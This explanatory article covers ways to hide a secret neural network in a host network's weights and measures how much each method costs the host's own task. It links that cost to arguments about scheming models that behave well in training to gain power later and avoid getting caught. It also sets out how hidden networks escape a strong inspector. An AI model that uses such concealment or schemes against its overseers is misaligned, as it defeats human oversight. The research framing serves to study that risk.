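# Second networks hidden in a host network's weights, and what they cost the host

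## Background: weights, capacity and the question of hidden policies

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. One collection of weights can serve as two networks. In their ordinary order, the weights do a task that anyone can see and test, such as sorting photographs. A short secret, called the key, gives a different order in which the same weights do something else. The visible network is the host network, and the one that appears only with the key is the secret network. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) built such pairs out of image classifiers in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*. These pairs are interesting for AI safety because researchers can measure how much worse the host does its own job when its weights also have to do another.

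### Weights, layers and training

A network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of simple units, or neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation. Every connection from a neuron in one layer to a neuron in the next carries a weight. To find a neuron's activation, the computer multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, adds one more adjustable number (the bias) and puts the total through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. In symbols,

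$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + b_i\Big),$$

where $a_j$ is an activation in the earlier layer, $w_{ij}$ the weight on its connection to neuron $i$, and $b_i$ the bias.

Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, illustrate the rule with a cartoon network that tells dogs, bears and humans apart. For one picture, the neuron for paws has a value of 0.17, the neuron for two legs 0.98 and the neuron for hair only on the head 0.76. Multiplying these values by their weights into the "human" neuron (0.2, 12.7 and 10) and adding the results gives about 20, which a bias of −9 reduces to about 11. For the "dog" neuron, paws have a weight of 18 but the other two have only 0.05 each, so the total is about 3.1. A bias of −5 takes that below zero, ReLU sets it to zero, and the network classifies the picture as "human".

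Features are the patterns that inner neurons respond to, here paws or legs. In a real network, training finds these patterns in the data without anyone choosing them. People recognise some of them afterwards, but most are much finer than a paw.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. At each step the computer runs the training examples through the network, computes the loss $L$, and works out the gradient: for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a little way in the direction that reduces the loss,

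$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W},$$

with the learning rate $\eta$ setting the size of the step. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) trains a network with 20 hidden neurons this way for 100,000 steps, and tracks the loss on a separate set of test points that never influence the weights. The final loss is 0.0105 on the training points and 0.0093 on the test points. Had the network merely memorised its training points, the test loss would probably be far higher. Nothing in the procedure requires the loss to measure a single task. Someone who adds a second task's loss to the first gets weights that are a compromise between the two.

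The usual score for a classifier is test accuracy, the share of unseen examples it classifies correctly. With three kinds of animal, random guessing would get about a third right. A language model instead assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its score is usually the loss itself, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats. Small differences matter, since a rise of 0.05 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about 5% lower.

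### Capacity and spare capacity

Capacity is how much a network of a given size can learn to do or store. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) distinguishes representational capacity, which is everything the network could compute under some setting of its weights, from effective capacity, which is only what a particular training procedure can reach. Effective capacity matters more for how much a second network reduces the host's performance, because gradient descent has to find weights that work for both.

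Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training language models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The team enlarged the dataset until the total stored stopped growing, which happened at about 3.6 bits per weight in GPT-style models. One model with 6.86 million weights stored about 27 million bits. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so file size is a poor guide to a network's capacity.

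Other measurements give different constants. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for small models that memorised random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per weight for factual knowledge. Capacity seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but the constant varies more than fourfold with the design of the network and the material it stores, and no one can look up how many bits a given host has free.

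Spare capacity is the capacity that the host's own task leaves unused. The classic sign of it comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which describes training standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with random labels in place of the correct ones. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, and training went much as usual. A network that can memorise arbitrary labels for a whole dataset presumably has more capacity than it needs to learn the correct ones.

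Research on pruning, which means setting weights to zero, also suggests that networks have spare capacity. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which 70–80% of a network's connections could be removed without harm, and infers that a network has room for three or four subnetworks. In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) zeroed half the weights of VGG-16, an image network trained on the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, and retrained the rest. Its error rose from 28.4% to 29.3%; with three quarters zeroed, it rose to 30.9%. They then trained the freed weights to recognise birds, cars and flowers. In the version that began with three quarters zeroed, the error on each new task was within 2.4 percentage points of that of a network trained for that task alone.

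Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, point out that networks can be pruned after training, but that attempts to train equally small networks from scratch had not reached the same accuracy. The weights that pruning removes may therefore be useful during training, so it would be a mistake to think of spare capacity as a block of idle weights. Spare capacity is also limited. Havasi and colleagues found that ResNet50, a widely used image network with about 25 million weights, could not support two independent classifiers for ImageNet.

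It is harder to tell whether large language models have spare capacity. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that their layers are redundant enough for engineers to delete some entirely. But Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store less than 4 gigabytes. Such a model always has more to learn, so a second network would probably take up capacity that the first task could use.

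### Three ways for one network to hold two tasks

Two tasks can share features, as in ordinary multi-task learning. In *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025), for example, a network passes data on how people travel through three shared layers, then uses four small output sections to predict age, gender, income and number of children. Training on all four tasks adjusts the shared layers, so a travel pattern that helps predict income can also be used to predict age.

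Two tasks can also share weights without sharing features. Suppose a neuron has three inputs with weights 2, −1 and 0. The first input raises its output and the second lowers it. If the same weights are reordered to 0, 2, −1, the first input has no effect and the second raises the output. Guo and colleagues reorder the weights of a whole image classifier in this way, using a keyed permutation, which is a reordering generated from a key. Each weight therefore has to work in two positions, one in the host and one in the secret network. Guo and colleagues stress that this differs from multi-task learning, because the secret network neither computes nor uses the features that the host computes from a photograph.

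Cheung and colleagues had earlier stored many sets of weights in one set by adding them together and retrieving each with its own key. In the simplest version, the key is a list of plus and minus ones that flips the signs of the inputs. They trained one network in turn on fifty versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Afterwards, it averaged 97.6% accuracy on the last ten versions, against 61.8% for an ordinary network. Retrieval is noisy because every other stored set causes some interference. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a language-model design that rearranges only part of the weights and leaves the rest in place for both models, so the models' features may not be completely separate.

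Tasks can also occupy separate parts of the network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and rebuild the pictures from that code. During training, they let pictures of the digits 0–4 adjust only the top half of the code and pictures of 5–9 only the bottom half. To check the separation, they trained a new decoder on the bottom half alone. It could rebuild 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every picture of 0–4.

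Such a division can arise without anyone enforcing it. Havasi and colleagues trained a network to take in three unrelated images at once and classify each one. Almost every internal unit came to respond to only one image, since features of one image do not help to classify another. Real designs also mix the arrangements. In PackNet, training on a new task may change only the freed weights, but the network also uses the weights from earlier tasks for the new task.

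How a second network shares the host's weights affects how much the host's performance drops. Havasi and colleagues fit two classifiers into ResNet50 by giving both the same image 60% of the time during training, which let them share features. The pair's averaged predictions were correct on 77.5% of ImageNet test images, against 76.1% for the ordinary network. Both classifiers were doing the same task, which is close to the best case for sharing. Still, a second task should generally reduce the host's performance less if it can use the host's features.

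### Sender, receiver and inspector

Guo and colleagues describe their construction in terms of steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking material. In their industrial espionage scenario, a sender inside a company trains a host network on a public task and uses a key to embed a secret network in it. After the company releases the host, a receiver with the same key downloads it and extracts the secret network.

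An inspector between the sender and the receiver has to decide whether the host contains a secret network. Guo and colleagues assume a strong inspector, who has every weight of the host and knows the public task, the secret task, and exactly how the sender embeds a network and the receiver extracts it, but doesn't have the key. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which says that the secrecy of a scheme must not depend on hiding its method. The key can be a few hundred bits, or a password that a person can remember.

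### Concealed policies and the question of cost

A model's policy is how it chooses what to do. A concealed policy is one it has learned but shows only in some circumstances. The model's input can determine which behaviour appears, so a concealed policy needs no sender and no key outside the network.

The cost of holding a second policy matters because of an argument about scheming, which is when a model behaves well in training so as to gain power for other aims later. *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out the extra reasoning this would take. The model would have to work out that good behaviour in training serves its aims, keep checking whether the moment to act had come, and avoid getting caught if it did harm in the meantime. Such reasoning may need extra machinery in the weights as well as extra computation. The post *Deception I ain't got time for that* concludes that a training process which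 favours programs that compute less may help to keep deceptive ones from being selected. How strongly training would push against the extra machinery depends in part on what the machinery costs, and the argument includes no figure for that cost. Experimenters can use hidden networks to estimate one, by training the same host with and without a second network in its weights and comparing the two on the host's own task. The difference is the main-task cost, measured as the host's drop in accuracy or rise in loss, or as the extra training it needs to catch up.

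## How a second network is stored in a host's weights

How much a second network degrades its host depends on which weights they share and how training handles conflicts between the values that suit each network. In the construction that Guo and colleagues first called TrojanNet, both networks use every weight, each in its own order. Later designs divide the weights. One freezes part of a finished secret network and trains the host's remaining weights. Another leaves gaps in the host's weights and uses a key to fill them with random numbers.

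### The keyed permutation

Most layers of an image classifier are convolutional. They consist of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the picture and respond to the same pattern wherever it occurs. A layer with 64 filters, each of which reads the outputs of 64 earlier filters through a window of 3 by 3 pixels, has 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 36,864 weights. Guo and colleagues write all the weights of such a layer as one list, $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_d)$, in an order that can be arbitrary but must then stay fixed.

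A permutation $\pi$ rearranges the list:

$$\mathbf{w}_\pi = (w_{\pi(1)}, w_{\pi(2)}, \dots, w_{\pi(d)}).$$

In every layer, the host $h$ uses the weights $\mathbf{w}$, and the secret network $h_\pi$ uses $\mathbf{w}_\pi$, a permutation of the same values. A pseudo-random generator turns a key into this permutation, which looks random but is always the same for a given key. Without a key, the software leaves the weights in place, which gives the host.

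The two networks learn together. At each training step, the computer draws $B$ examples of the public task and $B'$ examples of the secret one. It runs the public examples through $h$, rearranges the weights, runs the secret examples through $h_\pi$, and adds the two average losses:

$$L = \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell_{\text{public}}\big(h(\mathbf{x}_i), y_i\big)}_{L_{\text{public}}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{B'}\sum_{i=1}^{B'} \ell_{\text{secret}}\big(h_\pi(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i), \tilde{y}_i\big)}_{L_{\text{secret}}}.$$

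The $\mathbf{x}_i$ are inputs and the $y_i$ correct answers, and a tilde marks the secret task's examples.

The update needs a gradient for the weights in the host's order. The public loss gives one directly. The secret loss gives a gradient for $\mathbf{w}_\pi$, in which each entry sits where the secret network used the weight. The inverse permutation $\pi^{-1}$ moves every entry back to that weight's place in the host:

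$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{public}}}{\partial w_i} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{secret}}}{\partial (\mathbf{w}_\pi)_j}, \qquad j = \pi^{-1}(i).$$

Here $j$ is the position in which the secret network used the host's weight $w_i$. Gradient descent then updates $\mathbf{w}$ once, using the sum. Guo and colleagues note that the two losses can have different multipliers if one task matters more, and that the method extends to any number of secret tasks. Each secret task has its own permutation and adds a term to the loss.

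### One update on four weights

Suppose a layer has a single neuron with four inputs and, for simplicity, no bias or ReLU. Its weights are $\mathbf{w} = (3, -1, 2, 1)$, and the key produces the permutation $\pi = (3, 1, 4, 2)$. The secret network uses the host's third, first, fourth and second weights, in that order, so its weights are $\mathbf{w}_\pi = (2, 3, 1, -1)$. The loss on each example is half the squared error.

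The host receives the inputs (1, 2, 0, 1) and should output 1. It outputs 3 − 2 + 0 + 1 = 2, which is 1 too high. With this loss, the gradient is the error times the inputs, so here it is (1, 2, 0, 1). The secret network receives the inputs (1, 0, 2, 1) and should output 5. It outputs 2 + 0 + 2 − 1 = 3, which is 2 too low, and its gradient is −2 times its inputs, or (−2, 0, −4, −2).

Those last four numbers are in the secret network's order. The first belongs to $w_3$, the next to $w_1$, then $w_4$ and $w_2$. Back in the host's order they read (0, −2, −2, −4). With a learning rate of 0.1, the update is:

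| Weight | Before | Host's gradient | Secret gradient, put back | Sum | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.9 |
| $w_2$ | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| $w_3$ | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2.2 |
| $w_4$ | 1 | 1 | −4 | −3 | 1.3 |

The two tasks' gradients cancel on $w_2$, so it doesn't change. On $w_4$ the secret task's gradient is larger than the host's, so the weight rises, although the host's gradient alone would have lowered it. The secret network now outputs 3.8, so its error has shrunk from 2 to 1.2. The host outputs 2.2, so its error has grown from 1 to 1.2. Gradient descent reduces only the total loss, which fell from 2.5 to 1.44.

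If the host had trained alone, the same step would have cut its error to 0.4. With the secret task included, reaching 0.4 takes six steps. If training continues on these two examples, though, both errors shrink by a fifth at every step and approach zero, because each example puts one condition on the four weights, and four weights can meet two conditions. A host with four independent examples would need all four weights to fit them, and adding a secret example would almost always leave some error. Even in this tiny layer, then, a secret task can slow training on the main task when there is spare capacity and permanently worsen the host's performance on it when there isn't.

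The example exaggerates the conflict because it has so few weights that the two tasks often use the same ones. In a layer with tens of thousands of weights, the two tasks' gradients should point in largely unrelated directions. Guo and colleagues compare the secret task's contribution to harmless random noise added to the public task's gradient.

### Shared weights without shared features

A filter detects a pattern through the arrangement of its weights. The permutation shuffles all the weights in a layer as one list, which breaks up those arrangements. In the layer with 36,864 weights, each of the 64 filters has 576. A random permutation scatters each filter's weights across all 64 filters, about nine to each, so none of the host's filters survives in the secret network.

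The permutation moves single weights, which matters because moving whole filters, and changing the next layer to match, would give a network that computes the same function as the host. Leaving every weight in place would make the two networks identical, and training would become ordinary multi-task learning, as Guo and colleagues note.

The secret network can't use the host's features, so it has to learn even common ones, such as edges, separately. Even so, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point in Guo and colleagues' main experiments with pairs of image classification tasks.

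### Layers, normalisation and outputs

A generator that receives the same key and the same length of list returns the same permutation. ResNet50, the image network in these experiments, has many layers of the same shape. With one key for all of them, the weights in each would move in the same way, and the relation between host and secret network would repeat from layer to layer. Guo and colleagues therefore change the key at every layer by applying a simple function $F$ again and again:

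$$k^{(l)} = F^{(l-1)}(k),$$

where $k$ is the original key and $F^{(l-1)}$ means $F$ applied $l-1$ times, so the first layer uses $k$ itself. $F$ can be as simple as adding a constant, provided the software puts each key through a cryptographic hash function before using it. Such a function turns even neighbouring numbers into unrelated ones, and neighbouring keys then produce unrelated permutations.

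Batch normalisation, a common step that keeps activations in a steady range, causes a different difficulty. During training, it subtracts each filter's average output over the current batch and divides by the spread. It also keeps running averages of both numbers for use after training, when inputs may arrive one at a time. Rearranging the weights changes a filter's outputs, and therefore these averages. In the four-weight example, the inputs (1, 2, 0, 1) gave a total of 2 with the starting weights in the host's order, but they give 2 + 6 + 0 − 1 = 7 in the secret order. Normalising the secret network with the host's averages would distort every layer.

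Guo and colleagues therefore store a separate set of batch-normalisation numbers for each key. The secret network's set adds only a handful of numbers per filter, against 576 weights per filter in the example layer, but it means the two networks take up slightly more space than one. Some other methods, such as group normalisation, compute the averages from each input and don't need to store them. Guo and colleagues used batch normalisation in their main experiments to make the results comparable with those of other models.

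The last limit is the number of outputs. The output layer has one output per class, and reordering its weights doesn't change that number. A secret task with fewer classes than the host's can use the first few outputs and ignore the rest, so a host that sorts photographs into 100 classes can hold a secret classifier for 10. A host with 10 outputs can't hold a secret classifier for 100 classes unless its builder adds 90 outputs that the host's own task doesn't use. Guo and colleagues consider this a mild limitation.

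### Freezing filters for the secret network

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Steganography of Steganographic Networks*, start with a working secret network, keep the filters that matter most to its task, and retrain the rest until the whole network does a visible task. Their main example of a secret network is a decoder that recovers messages hidden in pictures, but they also apply the method to ordinary networks.

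To choose the filters, they measure how strongly each task's loss reacts to each filter. For filter $i$ in layer $l$, the secret task's score is

$$E_i^l = \operatorname{mean}\left|\frac{\partial L_{\text{secret}}}{\partial W_i^l}\right| + \operatorname{mean}\left|\frac{\partial L_{\text{secret}}}{\partial W_{:,i}^{l+1}}\right|,$$

where $W_i^l$ is the filter itself and $W_{:,i}^{l+1}$ are the weights through which the next layer reads its output. The visible task's score $T_i^l$ has the same form with the other loss. The ranking then uses

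$$\alpha_i^l = E_i^l - \lambda_g T_i^l, \qquad \lambda_g = 0.01.$$

A filter ranks high if the secret task is sensitive to it and the visible task is not. With $\lambda_g$ at 0.01, the visible task has little influence on the ranking unless its gradients are much larger than the secret task's.

The top filters form a smaller network, $\Theta^S$, which Li and colleagues first fine-tune on the secret task:

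$$\Theta^S \leftarrow \Theta^S - \lambda_e \nabla_{\Theta^S} L_{\text{secret}}(\Theta^S).$$

They then freeze it, give all the other filters fresh random weights, and train the full network $\Theta$ on the visible task:

$$\Theta \leftarrow \Theta - \lambda_t\, M \odot \nabla_{\Theta} L_{\text{visible}}(\Theta).$$

Here $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_t$ are learning rates, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the mask $M$ is 0 for every frozen weight and 1 for the rest. In the four-weight example, a mask of (0, 1, 1, 0) would change the host's gradient from (1, 2, 0, 1) to (0, 2, 0, 0). Only $w_2$ would change, from −1 to −1.2, and the host's error would fall from 1 to 0.6. The host learns more slowly than it would alone, but no secret gradient counteracts its updates.

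The secret network consists only of the frozen filters, while the host runs on the whole network, including those filters. The host can therefore use any frozen filter that happens to detect something useful for the visible task. PackNet reuses earlier tasks' weights in much the same way, but here the visible task is trained after the secret one.

Li and colleagues shrink the frozen part by 10% each round, so after round $t$ it contains a share $0.9^t$ of the original filters (90%, then 81%, then 73%). They stop once both tasks are within set limits of their original performance, or once the secret task has lost too much. Afterwards, one bit per filter records whether it belongs to the secret network. The last binary digits of some of the host's weights store this map and the secret network's batch-normalisation averages, and the key determines which weights are used.

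Differing output sizes are less of a problem here than with a permutation. If the secret network has too few outputs for the visible task, Li and colleagues add some. If it has too many, they turn its output layer into an inner layer and add a new output layer after it. These additions enlarged the network by less than 0.2% in every experiment.

They tested three pairs of tasks. For each pair, they compared the secret network before and after hiding it, and the host with a network of the same design trained only on the visible task. The noise-removal score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), which compares a restored picture with the original. A rise of 10 dB means the squared error is a tenth as large. The score for outlining pets is the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap, as a percentage of their combined area.

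| Secret task | Before | Recovered from host | Visible task | Trained alone | With secret network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding hidden messages (wrong bits per 100,000) | 6.68 | 6.68 | Traffic signs | 99.97% | 99.81% |
| Recognising clothing | 93.99% | 93.80% | CIFAR-10 photographs | 93.46% | 93.02% |
| Removing noise | 28.98 dB | 28.92 dB | Outlining pets | 87.68% | 87.05% |

The hosts lost between 0.16 and 0.63 percentage points, and the secret networks lost almost nothing. Each score is given without the spread between runs. The traffic-sign difference may be partly chance, since Guo and colleagues ran a different network on traffic signs five times and got a standard deviation of 0.20 points. Their CIFAR-10 runs varied by only 0.07 points, which makes the drop of 0.44 harder to attribute to chance.

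The procedure kept taking filters from the secret network until the host's loss on the visible task was within a limit of 0.01, or one percentage point. This is partly why all three hosts lost less than a point. The experiment does show that a secret network can lose enough filters to meet the limit and still work almost as well as before. But all three secret tasks were fairly small for the networks that did them, and a network with a harder task might not be able to lose as many filters.

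*Towards Deep Network Steganography* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a variant by the same group that recovers the secret network exactly. It leaves every weight of the secret network unchanged and inserts new filters between the existing ones, at the 30% of positions where the visible task's gradients, averaged over the two neighbouring filters, are highest. For the visible task, it trains only the new filters and the weights that connect them to later layers. The host has to be larger than the secret network, at 1.52 times its size in one experiment and 1.60 times in the other.

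About two thirds of the host's weights are then frozen at values set for the hidden task. The host still scored only about one point lower on the visible task than a network of the same enlarged size in which every weight could be trained. It reached 90.52% instead of 91.45% on CIFAR-10, and 75.43% instead of 76.67% on outlining pets. Part of this drop may come from terms in the training loss that serve neither task.

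The number and position of the free filters both affect the host's score. The score rose steadily as Li and colleagues added filters. To reach 90% on CIFAR-10, the network had to be about 1.3 times the secret network's size if the filters' positions were well chosen and about 1.8 times if they were random. The number of free weights is therefore a poor predictor of how much the host will lose.

### Filling gaps with key-generated weights

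With frozen filters, each secret network needs its own map. The group's next design needs no map and holds two secret networks at once. *Purified and Unified Steganographic Network* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a host, PUSNet, trained to remove noise from photographs. One key turns PUSNet into a network that hides a picture inside another picture, the cover, and a different key turns it into one that recovers the hidden picture.

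A mask $M$ divides the positions in the network into two groups. Positions where $M$ is 1 hold trained weights $W$, the same in all three networks. In the host, the remaining positions hold zeros. A key fills them with numbers:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{host:}\quad & N[W \odot M](x_{\text{noisy}}) \to x_{\text{clean}} \\
\text{hiding:}\quad & N[W \odot M + W_e \odot \overline{M}](x_{\text{cover}}, x_{\text{hidden}}) \to x_{\text{combined}} \\
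\text{recovery:}\quad & N[W \odot M + W_r \odot \overline{M}](x_{\text{combined}}) \to x_{\text{hidden}}
\end{aligned}
$$

$N[\cdot]$ is the network with the weights in the brackets, and $\overline{M}$ is the opposite of $M$. The numbers $W_e$ and $W_r$ are random, and each key is the seed of the generator that produces them. The same seed always gives the same numbers. *StegaINR4MIH* (2024), which uses the same technique to hide several pictures in one network, draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output neurons. This is a standard way to set a network's weights before training.

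PUSNet creates the mask by ranking the network's random starting weights by size and keeping the positions of the largest 90% for training. In a layer of ten weights, nine would be the same in all three networks. The tenth would be 0 in the host, perhaps 0.07 under the hiding key and −0.12 under the recovery key.

The key's numbers never change during training, and they contain nothing about either secret task. All the learning takes place in the shared weights, $W_s$:

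$$W_s \leftarrow W_s - \alpha\left(\lambda_e \nabla_{W_s} L_{\text{hiding}} + \lambda_r \nabla_{W_s} L_{\text{recovery}} + \lambda_d \nabla_{W_s} L_{\text{denoising}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The random numbers shift the activations in every layer, and training finds shared weights for which each set of shifts leads to a different output. Since the shared weights stay in the same positions, the three networks can have features in common, which the keyed permutation prevents.

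PUSNet avoids some of the practical difficulties. It uses group normalisation, so there are no running averages to store for each key. It outputs a picture the same size as its input, which suits both denoising and recovery. For hiding, which needs two input pictures, the software runs the first nine layers separately on each picture, splits the tenth layer's filters between them, and joins the results for the remaining layers.

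The PUSNet experiments include a separate network trained only for denoising, which shows how much denoising quality the host loses. On three sets of test photographs, this network scored 33.03, 33.68 and 33.66 dB, while PUSNet scored 32.25, 32.95 and 32.96 dB. PUSNet's scores are 0.70 to 0.78 dB lower, which means its squared error is roughly 17 to 20% higher. This gap is small compared with the improvement of more than 10 dB that either network makes to the noisy pictures, but it appears on all three sets. The multipliers in the update probably contribute to it, because the host's own task had the lowest weight, with $\lambda_d$ at 0.25, compared with 1.0 for $\lambda_e$ and 0.75 for $\lambda_r$.

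How much performance the secret tasks lose is harder to determine, because no one trained the same architecture on those tasks alone. Compared with four networks built specifically for hiding pictures, PUSNet came second at hiding, with 38.15 dB on one test set, and last at recovery, with 26.88 dB against 28.42 to 30.52 for the others. But when Wei, Tseng and colleagues (2026) retrained all five designs for *Multi-User Multi-Key Image Steganography with Key Isolation*, PUSNet did best at recovery. Because PUSNet's recovery ranking depends on the training set-up, these comparisons can't show how much a secret network loses by being stored in a host.

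Li and colleagues also compared PUSNet with frozen filters, using denoising as the visible task. The host with frozen filters lost 1.24 dB, which means its squared error rose by about a third, while PUSNet lost 0.73 dB. But the secret decoder in the frozen filters recovered pictures at 28.52 dB, compared with 26.96 dB for PUSNet's. That decoder had scored 28.81 dB as a separate network, so freezing lowered its score by only about 0.3 dB. The two hosts had different architectures, and PUSNet held two secret networks while the other host held one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the storage method. The results do fit how the two methods work, since freezing protects the secret network and leaves the host to adapt, whereas PUSNet's joint training spreads the loss over all the tasks.

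Wei and colleagues show how much PUSNet's networks can overlap. They trained it with two pairs of keys at once, each pair having one key for hiding pictures and one for recovering them. With the right recovery key, PUSNet recovered hidden pictures at about 29.2 dB. Using the other pair's recovery key made almost no difference, giving 29.5 dB in one direction and 28.4 dB in the other. A plot of the networks' internal features showed the same overlap. The original loss does not make two secret networks learn different features when they do the same job and share most of their weights.

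To separate them, Wei and colleagues added a penalty for every picture that came back under the wrong key:

$$L_{\text{mki}} = \sum_{i \neq j} \left\| N[W \odot M + W_r^{j} \odot \overline{M}](x_{\text{combined}}^{i}) - x_{\text{cover}} \right\|^2.$$

With this penalty, a picture hidden with key pair $i$ should produce only the cover when the recovery key comes from pair $j$. Recovery with the wrong key fell below 9 dB, which is unusable, and recovery with the right key rose to about 32 dB, but hiding quality fell from 38.1 to 33.8 dB. The keyed permutation doesn't need such a penalty because it gives each network a different arrangement of weights from the start.

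The fraction of shared weights also affects quality. When half the positions held shared weights, recovery with the right key averaged about 29 dB for two pairs of keys, 24 dB for three and 23 dB for four. With 90% shared, the averages were about 33, 25 and 29 dB, so three pairs did worse than four. This irregularity suggests that chance in training accounts for some of the differences. The scores measure only the secret networks, not the denoising host.

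### What each design shares and reserves

With a keyed permutation or PUSNet, training updates the same weights for all tasks throughout, and the multipliers on the tasks' losses influence which task performs worse when they conflict. Frozen or inserted filters belong to a secret network that is finished before the host's training starts, so the host's training can adjust only the remaining weights.

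| Design | Weights that both networks use | Weights reserved for one purpose | What the key supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed permutation | All of them, in a different order in each network | None, apart from a set of batch-normalisation numbers for each key | The order of the weights in every layer |
| Frozen filters | The frozen filters, which make up the whole secret network and part of the host | The retrained filters, which only the host uses | The location of the map that marks the frozen filters |
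| Inserted filters | The whole secret network, unchanged | The inserted filters, which only the host uses | The location of the map and the means to decrypt it |
| Key-generated weights (PUSNet) | About 90% of positions, with the same values in the same order | About 10% of positions, which hold zeros in the host | The random numbers that fill those positions |

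## What an image classifier loses as hidden networks are added

In the four-weight example, a second task slowed the host's training but left no lasting error, because four weights were enough for both tasks. Guo and colleagues ran a full-size version of that test on ResNet50, which has roughly 25 million weights, many more than a small image-classification task needs. With the usual batch normalisation, one hidden task rarely changed the host's accuracy by more than chance would. Three hidden tasks clearly reduced its accuracy, by an amount that depended heavily on how the network normalised its activations.

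### One hidden task

Guo and colleagues used four sets of small images: CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle), CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign). They trained ResNet50 on each set alone and then on every pair, with a keyed permutation between the two tasks, and repeated each training run five times. Both tasks count equally in the total loss, so either can be treated as the host's task, and each pair shows how each task affects the other.

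With batch normalisation, ResNet50 trained on one task alone got 94.45% of CIFAR-10 right, 75.14% of CIFAR-100, 97.94% of the house numbers and 97.61% of the traffic signs. Holding a second task changed these scores by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Task measured | With CIFAR-10 | With CIFAR-100 | With house numbers | With traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.45 |
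| CIFAR-100 | +0.01 | – | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| House numbers | +0.02 | +0.06 | – | −0.20 |
| Traffic signs | −0.20 | −0.36 | −0.28 | – |

The average change is a drop of 0.1 points, and five of the twelve changes are rises. Most of the changes are small enough to be chance, but the drops of 0.45 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.20 on house numbers are not. CIFAR-10 scores had a standard deviation between runs of 0.07 points when the task was alone and 0.12 with traffic signs. The difference between the two five-run averages therefore has a standard error of about 0.06, and the drop is about seven times that. The drop on house numbers is between four and five times its standard error. The three drops on traffic signs are weaker evidence because all three are measured against the same five baseline runs, which may have scored high by chance.

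Hiding a traffic-sign network reduced the host's performance the most, whether the host classified CIFAR-10 images or house numbers. Traffic signs are easy for ResNet50 to classify, though, and their dataset, GTSRB, has fewer training pictures than either of the other two. Neither the difficulty of a hidden task nor the size of its dataset reliably predicts how much it will reduce the host's performance.

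The same partner, traffic signs, reduced accuracy more when the network had to output the house-number digit as a quantity, using one output instead of ten. This network was right 95.82% of the time alone and 94.04% with traffic signs, which is 43% more errors. Guo and colleagues call the effect of this kind of pairing negligible, and for the other two partners it was at most 0.35 points. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 75.14% to 76.39% when it was paired with the digit task, which is too large a gain to put down to chance. Perhaps the second task's gradients act like the random noise sometimes added to keep a network from memorising its training pictures.

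### Four tasks at once

Guo and colleagues also trained one ResNet50 on all four tasks, using a different arrangement of the weights for each task. They trained one version with batch normalisation and another with group normalisation, again with five runs each.

| Task | Batch norm: alone | Batch norm: all four | Extra errors | Group norm: alone | Group norm: all four | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
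| CIFAR-10 | 94.45% | 93.83% | 11% | 93.35% | 90.04% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.14% | 74.89% | 1% | 68.22% | 65.81% | 8% |
| House numbers | 97.94% | 97.73% | 10% | 97.87% | 96.75% | 53% |
| Traffic signs | 97.61% | 97.52% | 4% | 97.83% | 97.11% | 33% |

When accuracy is already high, a drop of a few percentage points can mean a large relative increase in errors. Under batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by only 0.62 points, but the error rate rose from 5.55% to 6.17%, which is about 11% more mistakes. Under group normalisation, the error rate rose from 6.65% to 9.96%, or about 50% more mistakes.

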